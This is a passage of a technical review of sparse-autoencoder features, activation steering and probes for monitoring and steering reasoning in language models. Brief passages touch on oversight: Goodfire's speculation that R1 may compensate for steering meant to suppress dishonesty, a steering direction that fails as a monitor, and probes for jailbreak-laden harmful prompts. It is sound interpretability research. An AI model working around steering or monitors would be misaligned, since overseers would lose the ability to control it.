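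This is still evidence of better answers, and the experiment compares steering with giving the model more time. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the features. The router learned from examples of successful correction. Comparing it with a random choice among the 15 features would show how much that training contributed.

In a smaller experiment on AIME 2024, subtracting the verification feature throughout the reasoning reduced verifications per response from 13 to 9 and average response length from 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one question in 30. The model's strategy clearly changed, but the test is too small to tell whether steering made the answers worse.

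### Starting a chain of thought with one feature

Steering can also determine whether a model writes out any reasoning. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same questions, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. They looked for the SAE features whose activity at the first generated token differed most between the two instructions, then steered each feature separately on training questions to find those that improved accuracy.

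Their intervention changes one feature at one token. With aₖ as the encoder's value for feature k before the SAE sets small or negative values to zero, it computes

aₖ′ = aₖ + α · (average |aₖ|)

and adds the resulting change in the SAE's reconstruction to the model's activation. Because the push comes before the cut-off, it can switch on a feature that was inactive. The model generates every later token normally.

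Results on GSM8K for four of the models show the effect, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Asked to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

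The steered models answered far more questions correctly because they wrote out their working instead of answering at once. An ordinary instruction has the same effect, and it did better than steering in five of the six models. Steering a model that had already received this instruction added at most five points and usually almost nothing. This suggests that the feature switches on a way of responding that the model already had, and there is little sign that it improves the reasoning itself. The practical advantage of steering is shorter responses. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B came within eight points of its best score while writing a fifth as much text.

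He and colleagues found no consistent gain from steering on GPQA, and suggest that those questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. A limit on response length is a more likely explanation. When asked to reason, three of the models averaged 495 to 510 tokens, with little variation, and scored below 20%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The limit probably cut them off before they could answer. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in a later experiment wrote thousands of tokens on GPQA questions and scored above 60%. The same limit may also have lowered the Qwen models' scores on GSM8K when they were asked to reason. If so, the results make steering look closer to ordinary reasoning in accuracy than it is.

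The feature does pass a kind of test that many reasoning features fail. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculation, the feature was even less active than when they asked for a direct answer. It was strongly active with several differently worded requests to reason. It therefore responds to more than these connecting words, though it may represent the request to reason rather than the reasoning itself. This would fit its activity, which peaks early in the response and then falls quickly.

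To test whether such features are necessary, they suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B throughout its step-by-step answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers became slightly longer, so long text does not guarantee sound reasoning. But suppressing 25 other active features at every token might be just as harmful, and without that control the result can't show that these features matter more than others.

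This steering could affect the rest of the answer through the altered activation, which the model can use when generating later tokens, or only through the word it led the model to choose. The earlier experiment that added "To" to a prompt suggests the word alone could matter a lot. Forcing the unsteered model to begin with the same word as the steered one would help distinguish these possibilities.

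### How hard to steer

Steering has no effect if the push is too weak and makes the model repeat itself if the push is too strong. Fang and colleagues chose a strength for each feature by starting at 15 on each validation example, lowering it by one at a time until the repetition stopped, and averaging the results. This finds the strongest push that still gives readable text, which may not give the best answers. The accuracy losses in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* suggest that setting the strength by a fixed rule can work badly.

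Reasoning models may respond unusually to increases in steering strength. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, describes early experiments with SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter R1. In most models, steering a feature more strongly makes the output focus more and more on the feature's concept until the text becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, the model returned to its original behaviour as the strength increased, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. One of these features made the model answer quickly when asked about the meaning of life, but only within a limited range of strengths.

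Goodfire suspects that R1 recognises its own confusion when steering is strong and compensates for it. That would matter for safety, because a model might work around steering meant to suppress dishonesty. But Goodfire had not studied the effect systematically, and a feature's influence could rise and then fall as steering gets stronger for more mundane reasons. Either way, a failure at one high strength doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

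Results from removing features can also be misleading. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* suppressed the most active features of a distilled DeepSeek model and found that mathematical formatting and boxed final answers broke down. The model also wrote more, with more comments on its own thinking but less content. Extra reflection can therefore result from damage to the model. An automatic grader that looks for a boxed answer may also record a formatting failure as a reasoning failure.

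### When to steer

Goodfire found that steering R1's chain of thought works only if it begins after the model has written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesizes that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt. In R1, tokens with unusually large activations appear near the end of the opening rather than at the very start of the response, where they normally occur.

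This seems to conflict with He's success in steering only the first token, but the models in that study had to choose between answering directly and reasoning, and that choice depends heavily on the first word. R1 was going to reason anyway and nearly always began the same way, so steering its first token could change little.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) looked at a later moment, when a model has reached an answer and can either stop or keep checking. In three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, 84–89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, yet the models typically proposed it five to nine times. Much of this checking doesn't change the answer, so it is a good target for steering. *VERS* (2026), one of several other attempts to shorten reasoning, cites an earlier method that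 steers along the average difference between long and short chains of thought.

To find a direction for confidence, Cheng and colleagues interrupted the model after each proposed answer and added a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding the resulting vector just after a proposed answer made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to be one like "wait" or "but". Subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely.

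The confidence vector doesn't seem to work by directly promoting or suppressing words such as "However" and "But". In Olmo 3, the words it promotes most include "flawless" and "perfected", and its opposite promotes "questionable". A second vector, built from the difference between final and earlier proposals, does act directly on words such as "However" and "But". The two vectors changed backtracking by similar amounts, although they are almost at right angles (average cosine 0.03). Only the confidence vector had much effect on the model's stated confidence.

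When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after a model proposed an answer partway through its reasoning, the model wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and proposed an answer about four fewer times. Steering the other way added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Steering therefore changed the models' strategy and could shorten their answers, but accuracy hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it nearly constant. In one example, Olmo reaches the right answer, 107, and then starts expressing doubt about it. With steering, it affirms 107 and stops.

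That experiment relied on a language model to find the proposals after the fact. In normal use nobody knows in advance where they will occur, so Cheng and colleagues also steered weakly and continuously, starting either at the beginning of the response or after 5,000 tokens. The table gives the average change over five benchmarks.

| Model | Steered from the start | Steered after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
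| Olmo 3 32B | 15.2% shorter, −2.3 points | 7.1% shorter, −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.4% shorter, −0.4 points | 3.0% shorter, +0.4 points |
| Distilled DeepSeek 32B | 20.0% shorter, −1.2 points | 10.4% shorter, −0.7 points |

The researchers suggest that early confidence is harmful because it stops the model from reconsidering steps that all later steps depend on. This is plausible, but the delay also reduces the amount of steering. Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end long before token 5,000, so the delayed version hardly steers them. On AIME, where the delay should help most, it restored most of Olmo's lost accuracy, but the DeepSeek model scored 58.3% with the delay, lower than when steered from the start (60.8%) or not steered (63.3%). A better test would compare the delay with weaker steering from the start that shortens the reasoning by the same amount.

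The confidence vector also shows that steering along a direction can work even when that direction doesn't explain the model's normal behaviour. In Olmo and Qwen, how strongly the direction was already present at a proposal correlated with whether the model then stopped (0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled DeepSeek model, steering along the direction worked but the correlation was zero, so a monitor that used the direction to predict when the model would stop would have failed.

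Other results suggest that steering every token is often unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly at the start, often for a single token, kept much of the control and did less harm to general abilities. The effect could persist through a chain of thought and change the format of the final answer. These findings fit He's results.

Another approach spreads a limited number of pushes over the response. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, set the probability of steering token t to

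pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ

kept between 0 and 1. Here eₜ measures how far the current activation falls short of the target along the steering direction, ēₜ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. The running average makes the method respond more to a sustained drift than to one stray token.

They tested this on toxicity and emotion in two small base models, using the same vector and strength for every method. One measure of quality was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. In the toxicity test on Gemma 2, perplexity rose from 23.0 without steering to 41.2 when they steered every token. It was 30.2 when they steered a random half of the tokens, and 23.9 when they used the formula to choose which half to steer. On the emotion targets, steering about half the tokens with the formula kept around 90% of the effect on behaviour.

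Eshraghi and colleagues did not test reasoning, and their rule doesn't transfer easily to it. The rule applies steering whenever the text contains too little of the target, which makes sense for a tone that should be constant. Backtracking should happen only when something has gone wrong, so a long stretch without it may be good reasoning. A useful rule for backtracking would need some sign of an error. In the earlier hybrid experiment, a complete reasoning model determined when to steer, which required running a second model for every token.

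### Predicting what a feature will do

Testing every feature takes a lot of work, so it would help to predict which ones will steer the model. The text that activates a feature is a poor guide. Anthropic reported a preliminary test of this in May 2026, using features from a relative of the SAE. Two features both responded to "green" and promoted words for green. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mainly fed into later features for colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

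The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the feature that affected the answer first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
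|---|---|
| Passages where it is most active | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages, plus the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than chance, and even the full information gave only a modest improvement on a very small sample.

Fang and colleagues had more success choosing features by the words they promote. Of the features that passed their keyword test, 61% could control a strategy in the DeepSeek model and 52% in Qwen, compared with 33% and 27% of an equal number of features chosen by ReasonScore, Galichin's measure of activity near reasoning words. Their result probably differs from Anthropic's because they steered the last layer, where nearly all of a feature's effect is its direct effect on words. In earlier layers, most of the effect can pass through other features. For the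 same reason, their finding that strategy features are rare in early layers may reflect the keyword test more than the model.

A feature that steers successfully may still disturb other things. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models, none of them a reasoning model. One measure was how consistently a feature changes the output:

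S = average over contexts of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

where Δᵢ is the change in the model's token scores in context i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all contexts. A score of 1 means that the feature always moves the scores along the same line. The other main measure was how many later features it disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output.

Duan predicted these from properties that require no steering, such as how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature's own and how strongly the feature directly affects words. Predictions of the plain count of disturbed features correlated with the measurements at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the model. The range was similar for a stricter consistency score, which drops the absolute value so that effects in opposite directions count against a feature. Predictions of S itself failed in Gemma 2, where the correlation was only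 0.03. The most useful property differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than those predicted to be messy (0.21 against 0.28 per unit of effect), but they were not reliably more consistent.

In Llama, even the features predicted to be clean had a consistency score of only about 0.22, so steering the same feature changed the output in quite different ways in different contexts. Duan steered only the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. Side effects could accumulate much more over a long chain of thought.

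## Do sparse autoencoders do better than simpler methods?

An SAE takes far more compute to train than a difference of averages or a linear probe, so it should offer something the simpler methods don't. Most direct comparisons use topics, such as baseball, or properties of short texts. Two of the steering studies below use maths problems, which at least require reasoning, but none of the detection studies uses long chains of thought.

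### Steering towards a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could steer two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models to include a given concept in their answers to everyday requests. For each of four layers, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with automatically written labels. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. The SAE needed no examples because it already had a feature with that label.

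A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the request and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five requests and reported the score of the best one on five others.

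| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Difference-of-averages vectors beat SAE features in 58.7% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, but both scored low on a scale that goes up to 2.

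The choice of concepts put the SAE at a disadvantage. If a feature's label is wrong, steering pushes the model towards what the feature actually does, but the judge scores the output against the label. The supervised methods learned from examples written to fit the label, so a wrong label did not hurt them. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. They also tried picking the SAE feature that best separated the training examples, regardless of its label, but this gave a slightly lower steering score (0.157).

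### The reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen answered with a different way of choosing and labelling features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of tokens in each post on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They then scored how well each feature matched each tag:

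F = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN count the correct detections, false alarms and misses. With their settings, c is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They discarded rare tags and features that did poorly on a quick estimate of steering ability, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

With these features, SAE steering on the larger Gemma model came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 on several forums, though prompting still scored higher. SAE features had scored 0.14 to 0.19 on that model in AxBench.

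Steering strength probably doesn't explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for each feature, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features. The scoring was also nearly the same, with the same three ratings and formula in both papers. Jørgensen and Hansen did use 20 requests per feature instead of 10, which makes it easier to find a good strength. But when they tested 100 random features using each feature's Neuronpedia label, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

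The remaining possible explanations are the features and their labels. In a further test, the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the selection itself helps. Leaving out the estimate of steering ability made only a modest difference, and so did using less sparse SAEs. The success of matching features to tags is a little surprising, because the matching is based only on when a feature is active. Anthropic's preliminary test with the "green" features suggested that when a feature is active is a poor guide to what it does. Topics may be an easier case, since a feature that is active throughout posts about baseball has a good chance of making the model write about baseball.

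The concepts for the new features were also easier. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because "baseball" is simpler to understand than many automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA or difference-of-averages vectors on the new topics, so their near-tie with LoRA compares scores on two different sets of concepts. They also kept only the tags for which the SAE had a good feature. AxBench is closer to the situation of someone who wants a particular concept and doesn't know whether the SAE has a feature for it.

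The reply therefore shows that AxBench underestimated what a well-chosen SAE feature can do, but despite its title, it doesn't show that SAEs beat simple methods. Its method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

In one of their examples, a model with a feature for alcohol turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. That response scored 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and the response scored 0. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for confirming what a feature represents.

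They also suggest that prompting is an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That training is a reason to use prompting if a developer only wants the behaviour. The case for steering is stronger where a prompt is unreliable, such as when a user might persuade the model to ignore it, but AxBench did not test this.

### Steering on maths problems

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, compared an SAE with a method that doesn't use one. They had GPT-4.1 write two solutions to each of 100 maths problems, one in words and one in symbols, and looked for the features whose average activity differed most between the two. They reasoned that features equally active in both mostly track punctuation and sentence breaks. Selecting features this way removes some noise, but it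 would also exclude any reasoning feature that was equally active in both.

They derived the other method by asking what an SAE would find if they had one. Let xₚ and yₚ be the average activations for the two solutions to problem p. If the SAE's directions are at right angles, the difference in a feature's activity is simply the component of xₚ − yₚ along that feature's direction. So instead of searching a dictionary, one can search for the direction u of length one that makes

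Σₚ (u · (xₚ − yₚ))²

as large as possible. The solution is the leading eigenvector of Σₚ (xₚ − yₚ)(xₚ − yₚ)ᵀ, which any numerical library can compute. (The SAE version adds up absolute values instead of squares, so the two are not quite equivalent.) The researchers tried the ten leading eigenvectors as steering vectors.

They tested both methods on the distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

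| Benchmark | No steering | SAE feature | No SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (300 questions) | 82.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| MATH-500, levels 3 and 4 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 73.0 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
| MathOAI | 78.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |

Judging by the percentages, SAE steering and the method without an SAE differ by seven answers on MATH-500, five on MMLU and two on MathOAI. These differences are too small to show which method is better, but they give no reason to train an SAE for this purpose. In two ordinary instruction-tuned models, SAE steering changed accuracy by −0.4 to +2.7 points. The method without an SAE raised accuracy by 1.1 to 4.0 points in a distilled Qwen model that had no available SAE.

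All these gains are probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues searched for good features and steering strengths on what seem to be the same GSM8K questions they report results on. They also didn't test random directions.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) compared SAE features with difference-of-averages vectors in two Gemma 2 base models. Both methods contrasted prompts with and without eight worked examples. For the SAE, Xie found features that were among the most active at the end of the prompt only when the examples were included, and chose one of them.

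Steering at a constant strength made the model write "Since Since Since". Xie therefore let the strength fall with the number of tokens t already generated:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

In the larger model it started at 400 and dropped to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, so almost all the steering happened at the start of the answer. Xie also tested adding a suitable first word without steering. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, counting only the last number in the output as the answer.

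| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 39.6 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| Difference of averages | 12.1 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Adding "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 15.1 | 38.9 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| SAE feature | 16.8 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 68.6 |
| Adding "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 16.4 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

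The SAE feature beat the difference of averages in three of these four columns. But difference-of-averages steering consistently made the models begin with "If" or "First", and adding that word by hand gave similar accuracy. Steering with the SAE feature was also always within about a point of adding its word by hand. Which method does better may therefore depend on which opening word works better. Xie concludes that steering mostly did about as well as a trigger word, and the worked examples did far better than either.

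Xie also tested formatting instructions, which have little to do with reasoning, with mixed results. Difference-of-averages steering produced valid JSON, a data format, in 98% of cases, against 44% for the best SAE feature. For writing in capitals, the SAE feature succeeded in 82% of cases, against 66% for difference-of-averages steering. Neuronpedia's label for that feature described rules and conditions in user agreements, so a search of the labels for capital letters would have missed it.

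Fang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for SAE features over ordinary vectors when steering towards reasoning strategies, but they could pick the best of many SAE features. Li's method without an SAE also supplied several candidates, and it performed about as well as SAE features. The advantage may therefore come from searching through many candidates, in which case sources of candidate directions that take less compute might work as well.

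### Detecting a known property

The evidence is more one-sided for monitoring, where the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe. AxBench also tested detection, using passages that included misleading cases, such as a word related to the concept but used in another sense. It measured each method by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so chance is 0.5. Difference-of-averages vectors reached 0.942 and linear probes 0.940, while SAE features chosen by their labels reached 0.695.

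Most of that gap came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the SAE feature, its score rose to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so even well-chosen features barely improved on word counts. Although the linear probe was one of the best detectors, its vector was among the worst for steering.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested probes on a task closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) of kinds that the probes had not been trained on. The team reports in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that dense linear probes, which read the whole activation, performed nearly perfectly, and that probes limited to a few SAE features did worse. They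 had expected the SAE probes to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a dense probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data and they thought an SAE probe would pick up fewer of these.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets because a single task could be unrepresentative. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question about a short text. Most of the questions concern facts, topics or style, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The closest to reasoning are a few about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

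For each dataset, they picked 16 or 128 SAE features by contrastive selection and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. To simulate someone with access to all these tools, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options to see whether including them improved the result.

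With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Evidently some of them looked better in validation than they were. The researchers then tried conditions where a few meaningful features ought to help:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
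| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets, for example translated into another language | SAE probes often worse |

One feature helps to explain the last row. It detected mentions of a living room almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in supposed reasoning features. A reasoning monitor would have a similar problem if training changed how a model phrases its thoughts.

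### How a weak baseline can mislead

The Kantamneni study also suggests why Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. The SAE probes used each feature's highest value across all tokens in the text, and the ordinary probes used the highest value of each coordinate of the activation. This puts the ordinary probes at a disadvantage because single coordinates have no particular meaning.

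Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, as long as the competing probes still used only the last token. They then gave the competition a better way to use the whole text:

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with wₜ proportional to exp(xₜ · q)

The probe learns two vectors during training, q to determine which tokens matter and v to determine what to read from them. Against this probe, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The relevant sentence in a long chain of thought could be anywhere, so this kind of probe is the baseline an SAE monitor should have to beat there.

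*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers worked harder on the baseline. They write that they had wanted SAEs to win, so bias against SAEs is an unlikely explanation. Across eight SAE designs released over about two years, newer ones performed slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The study and the DeepMind post share authors, including Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, so they are not fully independent. A separate group at Stanford reached a similar conclusion in AxBench.

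### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. After the harmful-intent experiments and related work, Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic SAE research lower priority for now.

The team later extended this into a general approach, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). It had been trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible. Now it starts from a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and checks progress against that task. It tries prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought first, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. The team still does exploratory work, but sets a time limit and then validates the findings on a concrete task.

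This doesn't rule out SAEs, but it means that someone who wants to monitor backtracking, for example, should start by reading the text and training a probe on labelled examples. That seems right when the target is already known and labels are easy to get.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair objection to judging a whole field by short-term tasks, but a weaker defence of SAEs in particular, since it applies equally to any method that has not yet proved useful.

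### Finding what nobody has labelled

A better defence of SAEs is that these comparisons all begin with a concept someone has already named, but a researcher using an SAE may find a feature that tracks something unexpected. Wu and colleagues note that their own supervised methods require researchers to specify the concept in advance.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found two good examples. One came from CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to detect bad grammar was often active on sentences labelled as correct, and many of these turned out to be ungrammatical. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. (An earlier check with human judges had put the disagreement at 13%, so some of the models' verdicts are probably wrong.)

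The other example came from a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. One feature separated the two fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops. Because of this, the researchers noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could score well by looking at the last character.

In both cases, logistic regression could have led to the same discovery. Checking where it disagreed with the CoLA labels also turned up ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers ran the other classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Still, they used the SAE to find both problems first and checked the simpler method afterwards, when they knew what to look for. They also point out that a probe gives one direction for the whole task, while an SAE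 can separate several properties that contribute to it. So SAEs have some support as a practical aid to discovery, but there is little evidence that they find things other methods would miss.

Both examples also started from labelled data, and the surprising finding was about the labels. The *Delta-Crosscoder* experiments are closer to finding an unknown behaviour, but the researchers knew the quirks in advance, so they could recognise the right feature. There is even less evidence for reasoning, since Zhang and colleagues were already looking for confidence when they found their confidence vector.

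A direct test would give two teams a model with a hidden flaw in its reasoning and tell neither what the flaw is. One team would have an SAE, and the other would have only prompts, transcripts and probes. If the SAE team found the flaw more often or sooner, that would be an advantage for SAEs, even if their features made poor detectors. The team could then collect labelled examples of the flaw and train a linear probe to monitor it.

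## Can internal features show whether a reasoning step is right?

A monitor of reasoning quality can predict whether the final answer will be right, check whether each step follows from the ones before it, or find the step where a solution went wrong. Most probing studies use labels for final answers, which are easy to produce because a program can compare each answer with a key. Labels for steps usually come from a program or a language model that reads the text, so a monitor trained on them learns to reproduce judgments made from the text.

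### An SAE for whole steps

The sentence-level SAE in RISE encoded one activation for each step. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained an SAE to rebuild the text of the step instead. A small transformer reads the context C (the question and all earlier steps) followed by the new step, and its last activation summarises them. An ordinary SAE encoder turns this activation into feature strengths z. A second small transformer receives C and z and writes the step out again, token by token. The loss keeps the usual L1 penalty but scores the rebuilt text instead of a rebuilt activation:

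L = −(average log-probability of the step's tokens, given C and z) + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The decoder already has the context, so z only needs to contain what the step adds. If the step copies a number from an earlier line, z only has to indicate which number. The penalty helps keep the encoder from including the background too. The target for the sum of the strengths is 10. Training raises λ by 1% when the recent average of this sum is above the target and lowers it by 1% when it is below. Training also adds a little noise to each strength, which stops the encoder from meeting the target by making all the strengths tiny.

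The target limits the total strength of the features but not how many are active. On GSM8K, an average of 29% of features are active in the version built from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16% in the one built from Llama-3.2-1B. Both shares are far higher than in ordinary SAEs.

Yang and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict properties of a step from z. A program checked the steps on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini judged those on MATH-500. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

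| Input | Step is correct, GSM8K | Step is correct, MATH-500 | Step fits its context, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Per-token SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

The step-level SAE did better on GSM8K and at judging whether a step fits its context, but not at judging correctness on MATH-500. Its features also predicted the length of a GSM8K step with an error of about 2 tokens, compared with 28 for always guessing the average. This is unsurprising because the decoder needs the length to rebuild the step.

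The experiment can't show that language models have at least some internal information about whether a step is correct while they generate it, as Yang and colleagues conclude, because the encoder is a separately trained model that reads the finished step. They also use it to score text written by other models. The encoder is in effect a small text model with a sparse layer, so the natural baseline would be the same small model fine-tuned to classify steps directly, which the paper doesn't include.

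They also used the predictions to choose among 16 sampled answers, weighting each vote by the predicted probability that the answer was correct. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this raised the accuracy of the two small models by 0.6 to 3.3 points on three sets of word problems. With the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, weighted voting got one more question right on AIME 2024 and brought no improvement on AIME 2025 or MATH-500.

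### Graphs of a step's computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied the model that wrote the step, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced parts of the model's layers with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a part's output from its input, and traced which features influenced the model's output at each step. They then gave a classifier summary statistics of the resulting graph, such as how many features mattered and how densely they were connected.

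Its AUROC for detecting incorrect steps was 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic, 0.76 on Boolean logic and 0.70 on GSM8K. On each task, the best of ten simpler measures used only the model's output scores, and these reached 0.76, 0.59 and 0.63. A linear probe on the step's average activation was barely better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.56.

Even so, catching 95% of the incorrect steps on GSM8K would mean flagging 80% of the correct ones. The error patterns also differed between tasks, and the researchers say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier. A program that reads the written equation would make no mistakes on arithmetic, since such a program supplied the labels. The graphs are more promising for explaining errors, and Zhao and colleagues report correcting some errors by changing individual features.

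In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) went further and tried to map how features depend on one another, but on a very small scale. They used GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, and an SAE with 256 features, of which 13 are active at a time. They fitted linear equations that predict the most common features from one another, using 300 prompts from each of three datasets. Setting a well-connected feature to zero had about 5.7 times the effect of zeroing a random one.

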